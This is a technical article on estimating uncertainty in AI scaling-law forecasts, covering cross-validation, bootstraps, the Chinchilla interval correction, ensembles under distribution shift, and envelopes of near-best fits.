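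| Sparse linear regression, 50 observations, 500 predictors | 22% | 12% | 1.27 |
| Sparse linear regression, 100 observations, 500 predictors | 27% | 5% | 1.89 |

The nested intervals are clearly better, though not exact, but they take a lot of computation. With ten folds, each random division takes 100 fits, and Bates and colleagues used 200 divisions. *Fast Computation of Nested Cross-Validation for Penalized Regression* (2026) addresses this problem for one family of models. Fitting a scaling curve takes little computation, but there are too few observations. With six models in three folds, the inner loop would have to fit each line to just two models, which leaves no residuals.

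### When the usual interval is justified

Later central limit theorems give conditions under which the cross-validation estimate's distribution around its target becomes approximately normal as the sample grows. *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error* proves this for independent observations from one population, provided that rare, enormous errors don't dominate and the fitting method is stable. Roughly, a method is stable if replacing one training observation hardly changes the error at a new point, after subtracting any change in the model's average error. The typical size of the remaining change must shrink faster than $1/\sqrt{n}$.

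Under those conditions, a valid 95% interval is the average error plus or minus $1.96\,\hat\sigma_e/\sqrt{n}$, where $\hat\sigma_e$ is the standard deviation of the individual errors. This is essentially the interval that failed in Bates and colleagues' example. That example had a small sample and many predictors, so the fits may not have been stable. The theorem also has a different target, the average error of the *K* refitted models rather than the error of the model fitted to all the data.

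In experiments on particle-physics and flight-delay data, the paper's 95% intervals had close to 95% coverage from 700 observations upwards. The researchers also compared two algorithms after making them less stable, by weakening the constraints on a neural network and deepening the trees in a random forest. The intervals for a single algorithm remained accurate, but the tests comparing the two produced a false winner more often than the nominal 5%. Two algorithms tend to have large errors on the same observations, so the difference between their errors varies less than either error does, and instability accounts for a larger share of that variation. Forecasters who use cross-validation to choose between two curves are making this kind of comparison, which is more sensitive to instability than estimating the error of one curve.

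An interval for the average error over all possible training sets must also account for how much the fits would vary from sample to sample. Lei (2025), in *A Modern Theory of Cross-Validation through the Lens of Stability*, says it is unclear how to estimate the total variance consistently without additional observations from the same population, and suggests holding out about √*n* observations. The extra variance is often small for methods that minimise the average loss, because near the minimum a small change in the parameters barely affects that loss.

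A forecaster with data on only a few dozen AI models has reason to doubt these results, because the theorems describe what happens as *n* grows and models from the same family are not independent.

### How much to hold out

With a fixed number of observations, a larger test fold gives a steadier estimate of the error but leaves less data for fitting. McAlinn and Takanashi (2025), in *Optimal Hold-Out Size in Cross-Validation*, put a formula to this trade-off. They ask how far the fitted curve $\hat f$ lies from the true one *f*, leaving out the noise $\varepsilon$ in the observations. After subtracting $\varepsilon^2$, the squared error at a test point is $(\hat f - f)^2 - 2\varepsilon(\hat f - f)$. Only the last term varies with the noise in the test data, so the average over *m* test points has the variance

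$$\frac{4\sigma^2}{m} \times \text{the mean of } (\hat f - f)^2 .$$

Suppose the curve is typically off by one point and the noise has a standard deviation of one point. In a fold of two models, the estimate of the squared distance has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1.4, so it is nearly useless. With 20 models in the fold, the estimate's standard deviation falls to 0.45.

McAlinn and Takanashi choose the fold size that minimises the sum of the expected squared distance and this variance. The analyst has to supply the noise level $\sigma^2$, because the data alone can't identify it. In their applications, the best number of folds varied with the data set, the kind of model and the assumed noise, and changing the number of folds sometimes altered the scientific conclusions. They therefore suggest reporting which number is best under each plausible noise level. That seems sensible,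 although few forecasters know the noise in their benchmark scores well enough to narrow the range of plausible levels much.

### Repeated splits of the same systems

An analyst can also split the data again and again at random and average the results. Eve, Varoquaux and Moreau (2026), in *Crossing the Validation Crisis*, start from a formula for the variance of the average over *R* random splits:

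$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{R}\,s^2 + \frac{R-1}{R}\,\tau ,$$

where $s^2$ is the variance of the error from one split and $\tau$ is the covariance between the errors from two splits of the same data. More splits shrink the first term towards zero, while the second approaches $\tau$, which reflects the limited data and which no number of splits can remove.

A common approximation sets $\tau/s^2$ equal to the share of data in the test set. With a 20% test set, the variance could then fall at most fivefold. Eve and colleagues found larger gains. In simulations, 200 splits reduced the noise from limited test data as much as a test set 5 to 15 times larger, depending on the algorithm. On real data, 20 splits had the same effect as up to about 11 times as much test data. They recommend splitting repeatedly, and there is little reason not to for a scaling curve, which takes a fraction of a second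 to refit.

Treating the splits as independent can make the standard error look much too small. Suppose one split has a standard deviation of 1 point and $\tau/s^2$ is 0.2. After 200 splits the true standard error is 0.45 points, but dividing the standard deviation by √200 gives 0.07. In the experiments in *Cross-validation Confidence Intervals for Test Error*, the usual interval from repeated random splits had coverage well below 95% in every case.

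The six-model example has only 15 possible splits into three pairs, few enough to try them all. Depending on the split, the average held-out error ranges from 0.88 to 1.54 points and the spread of fold errors from 0.04 to 0.67. A developer who happened to leave out models 1 and 4, then 2 and 5, then 3 and 6 could report an error of 0.92 ± 0.04 points, which looks very precise. Averaging over all 15 splits gives 1.15 points and removes the effect of choosing a particular split.

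But the developer still has only six models. If the fourth scored 40% partly because of a lucky random start, that score is in the data for all 15 splits. Even if the straight line were correct, the average error would vary between sets of six models trained at the same compute levels, with a standard deviation of at least a third of its value. None of the six used more than 10²¹·⁵ FLOPs, so every held-out error comes from at or below that level. To get an error from the region being forecast, the developer would have to train another model, such as one with ten times as much compute.

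## Ensembles and bootstraps

Cross-validation produces *K* fitted models. Many researchers use these as a cross-validation ensemble, averaging their predictions and treating the disagreement between them as the uncertainty of the average. A deep ensemble consists of several neural networks trained on the same data from different random starts, and the bootstrap refits a model to resampled data. All three methods turn disagreement between fitted models into an error bar, but the models disagree for different reasons.

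| Method | What differs between members | What all members share |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-validation ensemble | The part of the data left out (and, for neural networks, the random start) | Most of the data, the kind of model |
| Deep ensemble | The random start and the order of the training examples | All of the data, the kind of model |
| Bootstrap | Which observations appear, and how often | The range of the data, the kind of model |

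Fitting a line by least squares has a single solution, so if the developer in the six-model example fitted it from many random starts, every fit would forecast the same 63.1%. The spread would be zero, although the standard error is 1.3 points. Random starts can matter for scaling laws with more parameters, because the optimiser may stop at different solutions. *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (2026) measures this variation by refitting each law with 30 optimiser seeds on the same data, and distinguishes it from sampling noise in the losses. For a formula with a handful of parameters, such disagreement mostly means that the analyst should try more starts and keep the best fit. Retraining a neural network, by contrast, gives another function that fits about as well, and the analyst can't tell which is closer to the truth.

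### Bootstrapping a fitted trend

With *n* measured models, an analyst can bootstrap the forecast at a new compute level like this:

1. Draw *n* models at random with replacement, so that some appear more than once and others not at all.
2. Fit the curve to the drawn models, running the optimiser until it converges.
3. Record the refitted curve's forecast at the new compute level.
4. Repeat a few thousand times.
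5. Report the standard deviation of the forecasts as a standard error, or their 5th and 95th percentiles as a 90% confidence interval.

*Fault-tolerant foundation models* (2026) uses 1,500 such resamples of its training runs to get 95% intervals for the parameters of a scaling law.

The bootstrap needs almost no correction for overlap. For a plain average, the variance of the resampled means is (*n* − 1)/*n* times the textbook variance of a mean, so with ten observations the standard error is only 5% too small. The correction is small because each resample is as large as the original sample and differs from it about as much as the original sample differs from the population.

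Drawing without replacement changes the size of the spread. If each refit uses *m* of the *n* observations once, the resampled means have a variance of

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left(1-\frac{m}{n}\right) = \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{n-m}{m}$$

on average. With 90% of the data in each refit, the last factor is 1/9 and the intervals are three times too narrow. *Scaling Laws for Looped Mixture of Experts* (2026) uses this scheme under the name of bootstrapping. It refits its law to 100 random selections of 90% of the runs and takes the narrow intervals as a sign that the estimates are stable. The factor of three is exact only for a mean, but those intervals are probably too narrow by something like it.

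### Points, residuals or groups

The recipe above resamples points, which keeps each score paired with its compute level, so it can handle noise that varies with scale. But it assumes that the models are independent, and it treats their compute levels as random even though the developer chose them. In the six-model example, a third of the resamples leave out the largest model, and 9% leave out the two largest. Six models also give only 462 different resamples, and six of those contain a single model repeated, which cannot determine a line.

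Resampling residuals keeps the compute levels fixed. The analyst fits the curve once, adds a randomly drawn residual to each fitted value, and refits the curve to these artificial scores. This assumes that the curve is correct and that the noise is independent and equally large everywhere. The residuals are also smaller than the true noise, because the curve has been partly fitted to that noise. For the six models, the method gives a standard error of 1.07 points, against 1.30 from the textbook formula. Multiplying the residuals by √(6/4) first, to allow for the two fitted parameters, removes the difference. A variant called the wild bootstrap allows for uneven noise by keeping each residual at its own compute level and multiplying it by a random number with mean zero and variance one.

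Neither method accounts for dependence between models of the same family. To do that, the analyst has to resample whole families, each with all its members. In the earlier example of five families of two models each, the average score has a true standard error of 0.45$\sigma$. Resampling single models gives about 0.28$\sigma$, and resampling families gives 0.40$\sigma$. The family estimate is still too low because there are only five families, and multiplying it by √(5/4) corrects this. METR's hierarchical bootstrap extends family resampling to several levels of grouping.

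Resampling model families can't reveal an error that all the families share. If a benchmark's questions leaked onto the web and every developer trained on them, all the scores would be too high in every resample.

### The Chinchilla interval

A well-known scaling law shows how a bootstrap can go wrong in practice. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models to find out how best to divide compute between a larger model and more data. They used the answer to build a model called Chinchilla. One of their three methods was to fit the formula

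$$L(N, D) = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where *L* is the loss, *N* the number of parameters and *D* the number of training tokens (pieces of text). Training compute *C* is roughly proportional to *ND*. At a fixed *C*, the loss is lowest where $\alpha A/N^{\alpha} = \beta B/D^{\beta}$, so $N^{\alpha}$ must grow in proportion to $D^{\beta}$. The best model size then grows as $C^a$ with $a = \beta/(\alpha+\beta)$. A value of 0.5 means that model size and data should grow at the same rate.

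Hoffmann and colleagues reported an interval for *a* of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) tried to reproduce it in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They recovered 240 of the training runs from a published figure, resampled them 4,000 times and got a standard error of 0.018. The resulting 80% interval is about 0.05 wide, roughly 50 times the reported width. Since standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of observations, the reported precision would have required about 2,500 times as many runs, or 600,000. The new estimate of *a* was 0.513, far outside the reported interval. It implied about 20 tokens per parameter, in line with the other two methods and with Chinchilla itself, whereas the original fit implied about 70.

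One of the 2022 paper's lead authors later explained that the team had averaged the fitting error over the runs instead of summing it, which made the optimiser stop too early. This happened in both the original fit and the bootstrap, so the refitted parameters barely moved from their starting values.

Sun and Xiao (2026), in *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures*, revisited the question using software that reads data points directly from the drawing instructions in a figure's file. They recovered 115 runs much more precisely than tracing allows. Independent refits gave an interval about 0.045 wide, so imprecise tracing can't explain Besiroglu and colleagues' result. Sun and Xiao also reproduced the narrow interval by using what they call a common shortcut, starting every refit from the same converged solution.

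The shortcut is harmless if the optimiser still reaches the best fit for each resample. Besiroglu and colleagues skipped the grid of starting points in their bootstrap because their optimiser got very close to the minimum without it. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) runs a wild bootstrap with 4,000 resamples and starts each refit from the base solution, so its intervals are sound only if those refits converge to the best fit. An analyst can check this by repeating some of the refits from scattered starting points. It also helps to compare the reported precision with the number of runs, since a few hundred noisy losses will rarely determine an exponent to three decimal places.

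The correction did not overturn Chinchilla's main advice. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, found that the original paper's parameter counts were ambiguous by up to 15.2%, but that all three ways of reading them led to about 20 tokens per parameter. Adding the same constant to every model's parameter count mattered much more. Constants from about −40 million to +40 million moved the estimate of $\alpha$ from 0.20 to 0.48. Including or excluding the embedding parameters, which represent the vocabulary, could cause such an error. Besiroglu and colleagues' bootstrap standard error for $\alpha$, 0.02, does not account for it, because resampling the runs cannot reveal a miscount that affects all of them.

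The corrected interval is still wide at larger scales. For models trained with 10²⁶ FLOPs or more, Besiroglu and colleagues found their fit consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter.

### Five folds against five random starts

Forecasters who use neural networks rather than simple formulas have to choose between a cross-validation ensemble and a deep ensemble. The best comparison of the two comes from medical imaging, where researchers often confuse them. nnU-Net, a widely used program for outlining organs and tumours in scans, trains five networks by cross-validation as standard, so a cross-validation ensemble is available without further training. *Lost in the Folds* (Kirscher, Bujotzek and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 14 studies of uncertainty in such outlines. In ten of the studies, the researchers said they had used deep ensembles, but in seven of those ten they had used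 cross-validation ensembles.

Kirscher and colleagues then trained both kinds of ensemble with the same architecture and settings. Each ensemble had five members. Each member of the cross-validation ensemble was trained on 80% of the data, and each member of the deep ensemble on all of it. They used three data sets in which several experts had outlined each image: pelvic MRI scans (GoldAtlas), abdominal CT scans (CURVAS) and photographs of the retina (RIGA). They assigned whole images to folds so that copies of an image with different experts' outlines would not end up on both sides of a split.

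The table gives three of their measures, multiplied by 100. Calibration error is the average gap between an ensemble's confidence in its labels and the share of those labels that were right. The failure-detection score is the average error on the images that remain as a user removes those on which the ensemble's members disagree most. The third is the correlation between the ensemble's uncertainty and the experts' disagreement across an image, and higher is better.

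| Data set | Calibration error, cross-validation / deep | Failure-detection score, cross-validation / deep | Match with experts' disagreement, cross-validation / deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoldAtlas | 19.3 / 16.7 | 9.7 / 9.3 | 54.4 / 54.5 |
| CURVAS | 19.6 / 18.3 | 4.6 / 4.4 | 50.3 / 49.2 |
| RIGA | 19.9 / 17.9 | 5.7 / 5.5 | 73.7 / 72.9 |

The outlines were about equally accurate. The deep ensembles were better calibrated on all three data sets, by statistically significant margins. Their failure-detection scores were also slightly better, but not significantly. Cross-validation ensembles matched the experts' disagreement better on CURVAS and RIGA. Kirscher and colleagues suggest that training on different subsets partly imitates the differences between annotators, and recommend cross-validation ensembles for that purpose.

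The differences were modest under distribution shift. Kirscher and colleagues tested the ensembles on images from another site or eye centre, and on patients whose cysts had changed the outline of an organ. The deep ensembles' calibration error was 0.8 to 2.5 points lower, but the difference was significant only on CURVAS. Their failure detection was better by 2.6 on GoldAtlas and worse by 4.3 on RIGA, with wide intervals that included zero. The GoldAtlas result comes from four patients.

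Each member of the deep ensemble had 25% more training data, so the experiment can't show whether the better calibration came from the extra data or from all members sharing the same data. A practitioner may not care, since both come with the method. But neither ensemble was well calibrated, as even the lowest calibration error in the table is nearly 17 points.

### Two hundred members

An ensemble of five models gives only a rough estimate of the spread in predictions. If the predictions were independent and normally distributed, a standard deviation computed from five of them would typically be off by about a third, and one computed from 200 by about 5%. In *Large-scale evaluation of k-fold cross-validation ensembles for uncertainty estimation*, Dutschmann, Kinzel and colleagues (2023) repeated two-fold cross-validation 200 times, so every compound received 200 predictions from models that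 had not seen it in training. They used 32 chemistry data sets, most of them on the biological activity of molecules, with five learning methods and four ways of describing a molecule.

The spread needed more members than the average did. Depending on the data set, accuracy stopped improving at a median of 18 to 40.5 members, while the spread's ability to rank the errors stopped improving at a median of 34.5 to 89.5. Accurate ensembles did not necessarily have informative spreads. On one data set the predictions were good but the spread hardly tracked the errors, and on another the reverse was true. Bootstrap samples performed about as well as half-samples on the eight data sets where Dutschmann and colleagues tried both.

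In theory, half-samples are a good choice because the factor (*n* − *m*)/*m* is exactly 1 when *m* = *n*/2, so the spread for a mean needs no rescaling. But Dutschmann and colleagues scored the spread by its rank correlation with the size of the error, which would be the same even if every spread were ten times too small. Their results therefore support using the spread to decide which predictions to trust less, but provide little evidence about whether it can serve as the half-width of an interval.

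They also had no reliable dates for the compounds, so they couldn't train on earlier ones and test on later ones. They note that future compounds are usually much harder to predict than a random subsample, and cite a warning that ensembles "fail entirely when bias is a dominant source of error".

### Deep ensembles under shift

Much of the deep ensemble's reputation comes from *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019). They compared several ways of estimating uncertainty on images, text and advertising data, using test data increasingly unlike the training data. They corrupted photographs in 16 ways, such as adding blur or fog, at five levels of intensity. Ensembles of ten networks did best on most measures, and five networks were enough to get most of the benefit.

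On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, a quarter of the corruptions produced a calibration error above 0.288 for a single network, above 0.180 for a single network whose confidence the researchers had adjusted on ordinary held-out images, and above 0.110 for the ensemble. The adjustment worked well on ordinary test images and under mild shift, but much less well under strong shift, and it made predictions on the advertising data worse. For every method, including ensembles, the uncertainty estimates got worse as the shift increased.

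Later work has cast doubt on the idea that disagreement between members explains the benefit of ensembles. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, confirmed that members disagree more on shifted images. But when they compared ordinary and shifted images on which the individual networks were equally unsure, members disagreed nearly as much on the ordinary images as on the shifted ones. They also found that one larger network could match an ensemble's accuracy and uncertainty estimates. Ovadia and colleagues had seen no such gain from doubling the width of their networks, so the result may depend on the architecture.

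*Is BatchEnsemble a Single Model?* (Zamyatin, Indri and colleagues, 2026) followed Ovadia and colleagues' protocol with a slightly different network. On ordinary CIFAR-10 images, the deep ensemble had an accuracy of 95% and a calibration error of 0.007. At the highest level of corruption, its accuracy fell to 57.5% and its calibration error rose to 0.206, which was still better than a single network's 0.323. The ensemble's members disagreed much more on the corrupted images, but not enough to make its confidence match its accuracy.

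### Why members can agree and all be wrong

River forecasting is closer than classifying corrupted photographs to predicting the performance of AI systems larger than any in the data, because floods sometimes exceed everything on record. Gallant and Wilson (2026), in *Ranked Right, Sized Wrong*, trained ten neural networks from different random starts to predict daily flow in 269 river catchments in western Canada. The training data ran from 1980 to 2005 and the test data from 2013 to 2022.

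For each network *m*, they split the error on a given day into two parts:

$$\varepsilon_m = b + \delta_m,$$

where *b* is the error that all members share and $\delta_m$ the part that depends on the random start. When we subtract one member's prediction from another's, *b* cancels, so the spread measures only $\delta$. Averaging more members does not help either. If *b* is 3 and $\delta$ has a standard deviation of 1, the average of ten members has a typical error of 3.02 and the average of a thousand has one of 3.00, while the spread stays at about 1.

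On ordinary days, the standard deviation of the errors was about twice the spread. On days when the flow exceeded a catchment's 1980–2005 maximum, it was 18 times the spread. If the errors were normal and centred on zero, a nominal 90% interval based on the spread would contain the true flow about 57% of the time on ordinary days and 7% of the time on days above the maximum.

The factor of 18 somewhat overstates the networks' failure, because selecting days by observed flow favours days on which the networks predicted too little, and because gauges are less reliable in floods. When Gallant and Wilson sorted the days by predicted flow instead, the ratio still rose, from 2.1 in the lowest tenth to 4.3 in the highest. A doubling of the spread went with a 2.5-fold increase in error, so no constant multiplier could have corrected the intervals.

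Even so, the spread ranked the predictions well. Discarding the 10% of days with the largest spread cut the typical error to 29% of its original value. But discarding the 10% with the highest predicted flow cut it to 35%, so the spread was informative mostly because large flows are hard to predict. When a forecaster applies the same check to AI benchmarks, a spread that grows with distance from the data may also look informative and still be far too small.

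Ensemble members can share an error for several reasons. Gallant and Wilson mention faulty weather data that all ten networks received. In a synthetic example in *Position* (2025), a penalty on complicated functions keeps every network away from the true curve in part of the range, and the networks disagree little there. *Comparative study of ensemble-based uncertainty quantification methods for neural network interatomic potentials* (2025) suggests that in extreme extrapolation the members may lack the information to differ meaningfully, so their predictions converge.

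Members of an ensemble can agree just because they are the same kind of model. A random forest averages many decision trees, each of which predicts an average of training outcomes, so it can't predict anything higher than the highest score in its data. Fitted to the six invented models, every forest in an ensemble would forecast at most 51% at any compute level, and far beyond the data they would mostly agree on a value somewhat below that. Straight lines fitted to the same data would keep rising. An ensemble of one kind of curve therefore leaves out the uncertainty about which kind to use. Curves of the same kind can also diverge. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) gives two power laws that fit almost equally well but differ 74.6-fold in the compute they predict at 300 times the training range.

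The bootstrap has the same limits. Every resample of the six models consists of scores at or below 10²¹·⁵ FLOPs, and resamples without the largest model stop at even lower compute. Resampling residuals produces new scores, but only by adding existing residuals to the fitted curve. An analyst can extend this to a prediction interval by adding a randomly drawn residual to each bootstrap forecast, though the interval's centre still comes from the assumed line and its noise from the smaller models. For the model with ten times the largest compute, this gives a standard deviation of about 1.7 points around 63.1%, after enlarging the residuals to allow for the two fitted parameters.

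## Curves that fit equally well and predict differently

Refitting a curve to parts of the data leaves two problems unsolved. The assumed formula may be wrong. Even if it is right, many sets of parameter values may fit the measurements about equally well but give different forecasts. More runs of the same kind narrow the range of parameter values but cannot correct a wrong formula.

### An additive law on a sparse grid

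*Skaling*, by Mathurin Videau and colleagues at Meta, contains a clear case of a wrong formula. The Chinchilla law adds separate terms for model size *N* and training tokens *D* to a floor *E*, the loss that would remain however large both became. Videau and colleagues raise the sum of the two terms to a power *k*:

$$L = E + \left(\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}\right)^{k}.$$

With *k* = 1 this is the Chinchilla law, so the new formula has just one more parameter.

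The researchers trained a grid of 134 language models, with 15 sizes from 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters and 16 amounts of data from 316 million to 316 billion tokens. They fitted both laws only to the two low-compute edges of the grid, which form an L. One edge has the smallest models with varying amounts of data, and the other has models of varying size with very little data. These runs used about a fifth of the compute of the full fitting grid. The researchers tested the fits on held-out runs inside the grid, 7 runs with larger models, 33 runs with more data, and three "far" runs with both larger models and more data. The far runs had 5.8 to 10.8 billion parameters and used about 10²² FLOPs each.

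The table gives the average error as a percentage of the measured loss, with its standard deviation over five cross-validation folds.

| Held-out runs | Chinchilla law | Law with the extra exponent |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the grid | 2.19 ± 0.10 | 0.33 ± 0.03 |
| Larger models | 6.09 ± 0.24 | 0.77 ± 0.44 |
| More data | 3.63 ± 0.13 | 0.55 ± 0.08 |
| Far runs | 14.63 ± 0.39 | 1.15 ± 0.53 |

A reader who read the ± as an error bar would have trusted the Chinchilla law slightly more on the far runs, even though its error there was 13 times larger. Each ± is the standard deviation of five average errors, not the spread of the predictions for any one model. If all three far misses have the same sign, which is likely with errors this large, the ± for the far runs is also the spread of the average prediction. Correcting it for the overlap between the five folds gives about 0.7 points, a twentieth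 of the actual error. With only three far runs, the 14.63% error is only a rough estimate of how badly the law extrapolates.

Some of the stability is artificial, because in every fold the Chinchilla law's fitted *A* ended up at 10,000, the highest value the researchers allowed, and $\alpha$ then hardly varied either. The other law's *A* was also at its limit. The limit on the Chinchilla law's *A* may also have made its error larger. On the full grid, its *A* settled near 500 and its average error inside the grid was only 0.81%, low enough to reassure most analysts. It still missed the far runs by 5.17 ± 0.28%, against 0.70 ± 0.39% for the law with the extra exponent.

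The Chinchilla law fails here because it treats the benefits of size and data as separate amounts to subtract. With the coefficients from the sparse grid, Videau and colleagues' formula gives a loss of 4.17 for a model with 134 million parameters and 316 million training tokens. Increasing the data to 154 billion tokens lowers the loss by 1.24, and making the model 80 times larger without more data lowers it by 0.15. An additive law has to predict 4.17 − 1.24 − 0.15 = 2.78 for both changes together. Their formula gives 2.10, because *k* is about 0.3, which means a larger model gains more from extra data. The edges of the grid mostly show the two benefits separately, so refitting the additive law to different parts of them doesn't correct the error.

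The extra exponent doesn't always help. Videau and colleagues also used 404 language models from *Predictable Scale* (2025), a project that proposed the Farseer scaling law. On the full grid, the two laws had similar errors on seven far runs, 2.46% and 2.31%. On the original Chinchilla runs, the Chinchilla law predicted larger models slightly better.

The two laws also give different floors. On the full Farseer grid, the Chinchilla law puts the floor at 0.45 ± 0.01 and the new law puts it at 0.03 ± 0.02. Both estimates look precise, but they can't both be right. Videau and colleagues explain that no run was large enough for the loss to level off, so the data determine the total loss but not how it splits between the floor and a slowly falling term. They therefore don't conclude that the floor is really close to zero.

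### Why the floor is hard to measure

Even when the formula is correct, small measurement errors can move the floor a long way. Take the simplest law with a floor, $L = E + A/C^{\alpha}$, and three runs at compute levels 1, 10 and 100. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the excess over the floor by the same factor, so $(L_1 - E)(L_3 - E) = (L_2 - E)^2$. Solving for the floor gives

$$E = \frac{L_1L_3 - L_2^2}{L_1 + L_3 - 2L_2}.$$

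The denominator measures how much the curve bends between the three points. It is a small difference between large numbers, so an error in any of the losses can change it considerably. Suppose the first loss is 3.000 and the third is 2.398. A change of 0.4% in the middle loss then has these effects:

| Middle loss | Implied floor | Forecast at 100 times the largest compute |
|---|---|---|
| 2.621 | 2.08 | 2.19 |
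| 2.631 | 2.00 | 2.16 |
| 2.641 | 1.89 | 2.12 |

The forecasts differ by only 3%, but the compute needed to reach a given loss differs far more. Reaching a loss of 2.10 would take about 180 times the largest measured compute according to the last row and about 140,000 times according to the first. The first row's curve never reaches a loss of 2.05, though the last row's does with enough compute.

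### Every fit that is nearly the best

*Ambiguous Fits*, by Bruno Mlodozeniec and Spencer Frei, examines how far scaling laws that fit about equally well can diverge. Analysts fit a scaling law by minimising a fitting loss, usually an average penalty on the gaps between the logarithms of the predicted and measured losses. They normally keep only the best fit they find, but Mlodozeniec and Frei consider all fits whose fitting loss is close to the minimum.

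Their synthetic example has ten runs between 10¹⁷ and 10²¹ FLOPs, with 2% noise. Two fits of the simple law with a floor have fitting losses within 0.12% of each other. At 300 times the largest compute in those runs, the two fits differ by a factor of 74.6 in the compute they imply for the same loss. All the fits within 1% of the minimum fitting loss predict a loss between 0.120 and 0.239 at that scale.

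But the curve that generated the data lies outside this range. It has no floor and consists of two power laws, with an exponent of 0.47 that drops to 0.33 at about 1.7 × 10¹⁸ FLOPs. At 300 times the largest compute, it gives a loss of about 0.045. The fitted formula can imitate the change of slope only by adding a floor, so its near-best fits all level off too early. The example therefore combines a wrong formula with loosely determined parameters. The residuals are a warning sign, since even the best fit misses by about 6% on average, three times the standard deviation of the noise. Zhao and Ren recommend checking residuals for trends before using a fit to plan a larger run, which would probably have exposed the wrong formula here.

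Mlodozeniec and Frei also fitted the five-parameter Chinchilla law to four real data sets: Krajewski and colleagues' models, Marin's Delphi suite, the runs behind Meta's Llama 3, and the original Chinchilla runs. They used the standard method, which starts a local optimiser from each point on a grid (here 3,125 points) and keeps the best fit. They then searched for other parameter values that fitted at least as well. At 300 times the largest compute in the data, the most extreme curves' estimates of the compute needed for the same loss differed by a factor of 14 to 146, depending on the data set.

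Some of this range comes from poor optimisation. The standard method's fitting losses were 2 to 180% above the minimum, and denser grids of starting points usually narrowed the range. But the search for alternatives was local and could have missed more extreme ones. A particular forecast can still be accurate when the range is wide. Marin's registered forecast for Delphi, for instance, was very accurate at about that distance.

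### How the envelope works

For the synthetic example, Mlodozeniec and Frei could prove that they had found the whole range. They used branch and bound, a method that divides the possible parameter values into boxes and rules out whole boxes at a time:

1. Rewrite the law so that raising any parameter raises every prediction on the data. For the simple law this is $L = E + G\,r^{s}$, where *s* is the logarithm of a run's compute relative to the smallest run, *G* is the smallest run's excess over the floor, and $r = e^{-\alpha}$.
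2. Take a box, meaning a range of values for each parameter. Its lowest and highest corners give the lowest and highest prediction that any fit in the box can make for each run.
3. Compare these limits with the measured losses. If a measurement lies outside them, every fit in the box must miss it by at least the distance to the nearer limit. Together, these unavoidable misses give a lower bound on the fitting loss anywhere in the box.
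4. Discard the box if that lower bound exceeds the best known fitting loss by more than a chosen tolerance.
5. From the remaining boxes, take the one with the highest possible prediction at the target compute. If every fit in it meets the tolerance, with a little slack, its highest prediction is the top of the envelope. Otherwise, cut the box in half along its widest side and return to step 2 with both halves.

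For example, let *E* lie between 1.0 and 1.2, *G* between 1 and 2, and *r* between 0.5 and 0.6. For a run with *s* = 2, the lowest prediction is 1.0 + 1 × 0.25 = 1.25 and the highest is 1.2 + 2 × 0.36 = 1.92. If the measured loss was 2.10, every fit in this box is too low by at least 9% on the logarithmic scale. A few errors of this size are enough to discard the box without trying any fit inside it.

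A similar search for the lowest prediction gives the bottom of the envelope. Finding each edge took less than a minute for the simple law. The search required too much computation for five-parameter laws at tight tolerances, so the ranges for the four real data sets have no such proof.

The envelope contains the forecasts of all fits within a tolerance chosen by the analyst. The method assigns no probability to any of these fits, so the envelope is not a probability interval. In ordinary least squares with ten points, three parameters and normal noise, a 90% confidence interval for the curve covers roughly the forecasts of all fits whose squared error is up to 51% above the minimum. A tolerance of 1% would give an interval with only about 20% coverage. Mlodozeniec and Frei use a different penalty, so these figures don't apply exactly, but their 1% band could easily be narrower than a conventional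 confidence interval.

They also treat the measured losses as fixed, although a second set of training runs would move the whole envelope. Every fit inside the envelope uses the assumed formula, so a guaranteed envelope could still miss the true curve if that formula is wrong.

### When the floor decides the comparison

Differing estimates of the floor were also the main reason the independent fits by Lourie and colleagues diverged at larger sizes. They warn that comparing two designs by extrapolating far enough amounts to comparing two estimates of the floor.

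This mattered when Lourie and colleagues compared two ways of building a transformer, the usual architecture of language models. Pre-norm designs rescale a layer's inputs before the layer processes them, and post-norm designs rescale afterwards. The researchers fitted scaling laws to models with 4 and 34 million parameters, checked them on models with 134 million, and then refitted them to all three sizes together. When each design had its own floor, the curves implied that post-norm would overtake pre-norm at sizes larger than any tested. When both designs shared a floor, pre-norm stayed ahead. The two assumptions had predicted the 134-million-parameter models about equally well, so the check could not show which was right. The researchers preferred pre-norm because it performed better within the tested range and was easier to tune, which seems a sounder basis than either extrapolation.

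In the same study, better measurements helped more than a change to the formula. Tuning the training settings separately for each combination of model size and data halved the squared error on larger models. Lowering the learning rate during training, which reduces noise in the final loss, cut the squared error by 98%. Forcing the exponents for size and data to be equal helped on one set of larger models and hurt on another.

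### Choosing the formula by its extrapolation error

In *Revisiting Neural Scaling Laws in Language and Vision*, Alabdulmohsin, Neyshabur and Zhai (2022) argued early on for choosing formulas by how well they extrapolate, since the best fit may not give the best forecast. They trained an image classifier on up to 500 million examples and modeled its error rate as a power law with a floor. Exponents from −0.24 to −0.40 fitted almost equally well. The best fit had an exponent of −0.24, but −0.40 gave the best predictions for one to two billion examples. Ten times more data removes 42% of the error above the floor with an exponent of −0.24, and 60% with −0.40.

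They also proposed a new formula,

$$\frac{\varepsilon_x - \varepsilon_\infty}{(\varepsilon_0 - \varepsilon_x)^{\alpha}} = \beta x^{c},$$

where $\varepsilon_x$ is the error after *x* examples, $\varepsilon_\infty$ the floor and $\varepsilon_0$ the error from random guessing. It lets the curve start flat, while the model is still little better than chance, and become a power law later. It gave the best extrapolations on more than 70% of 72 image tasks. In most of these tests, however, the researchers fitted the first half of the range and predicted the second, so they never went beyond twice the fitted range. Success at that distance is weak evidence about a forecast at 100 times the largest compute.

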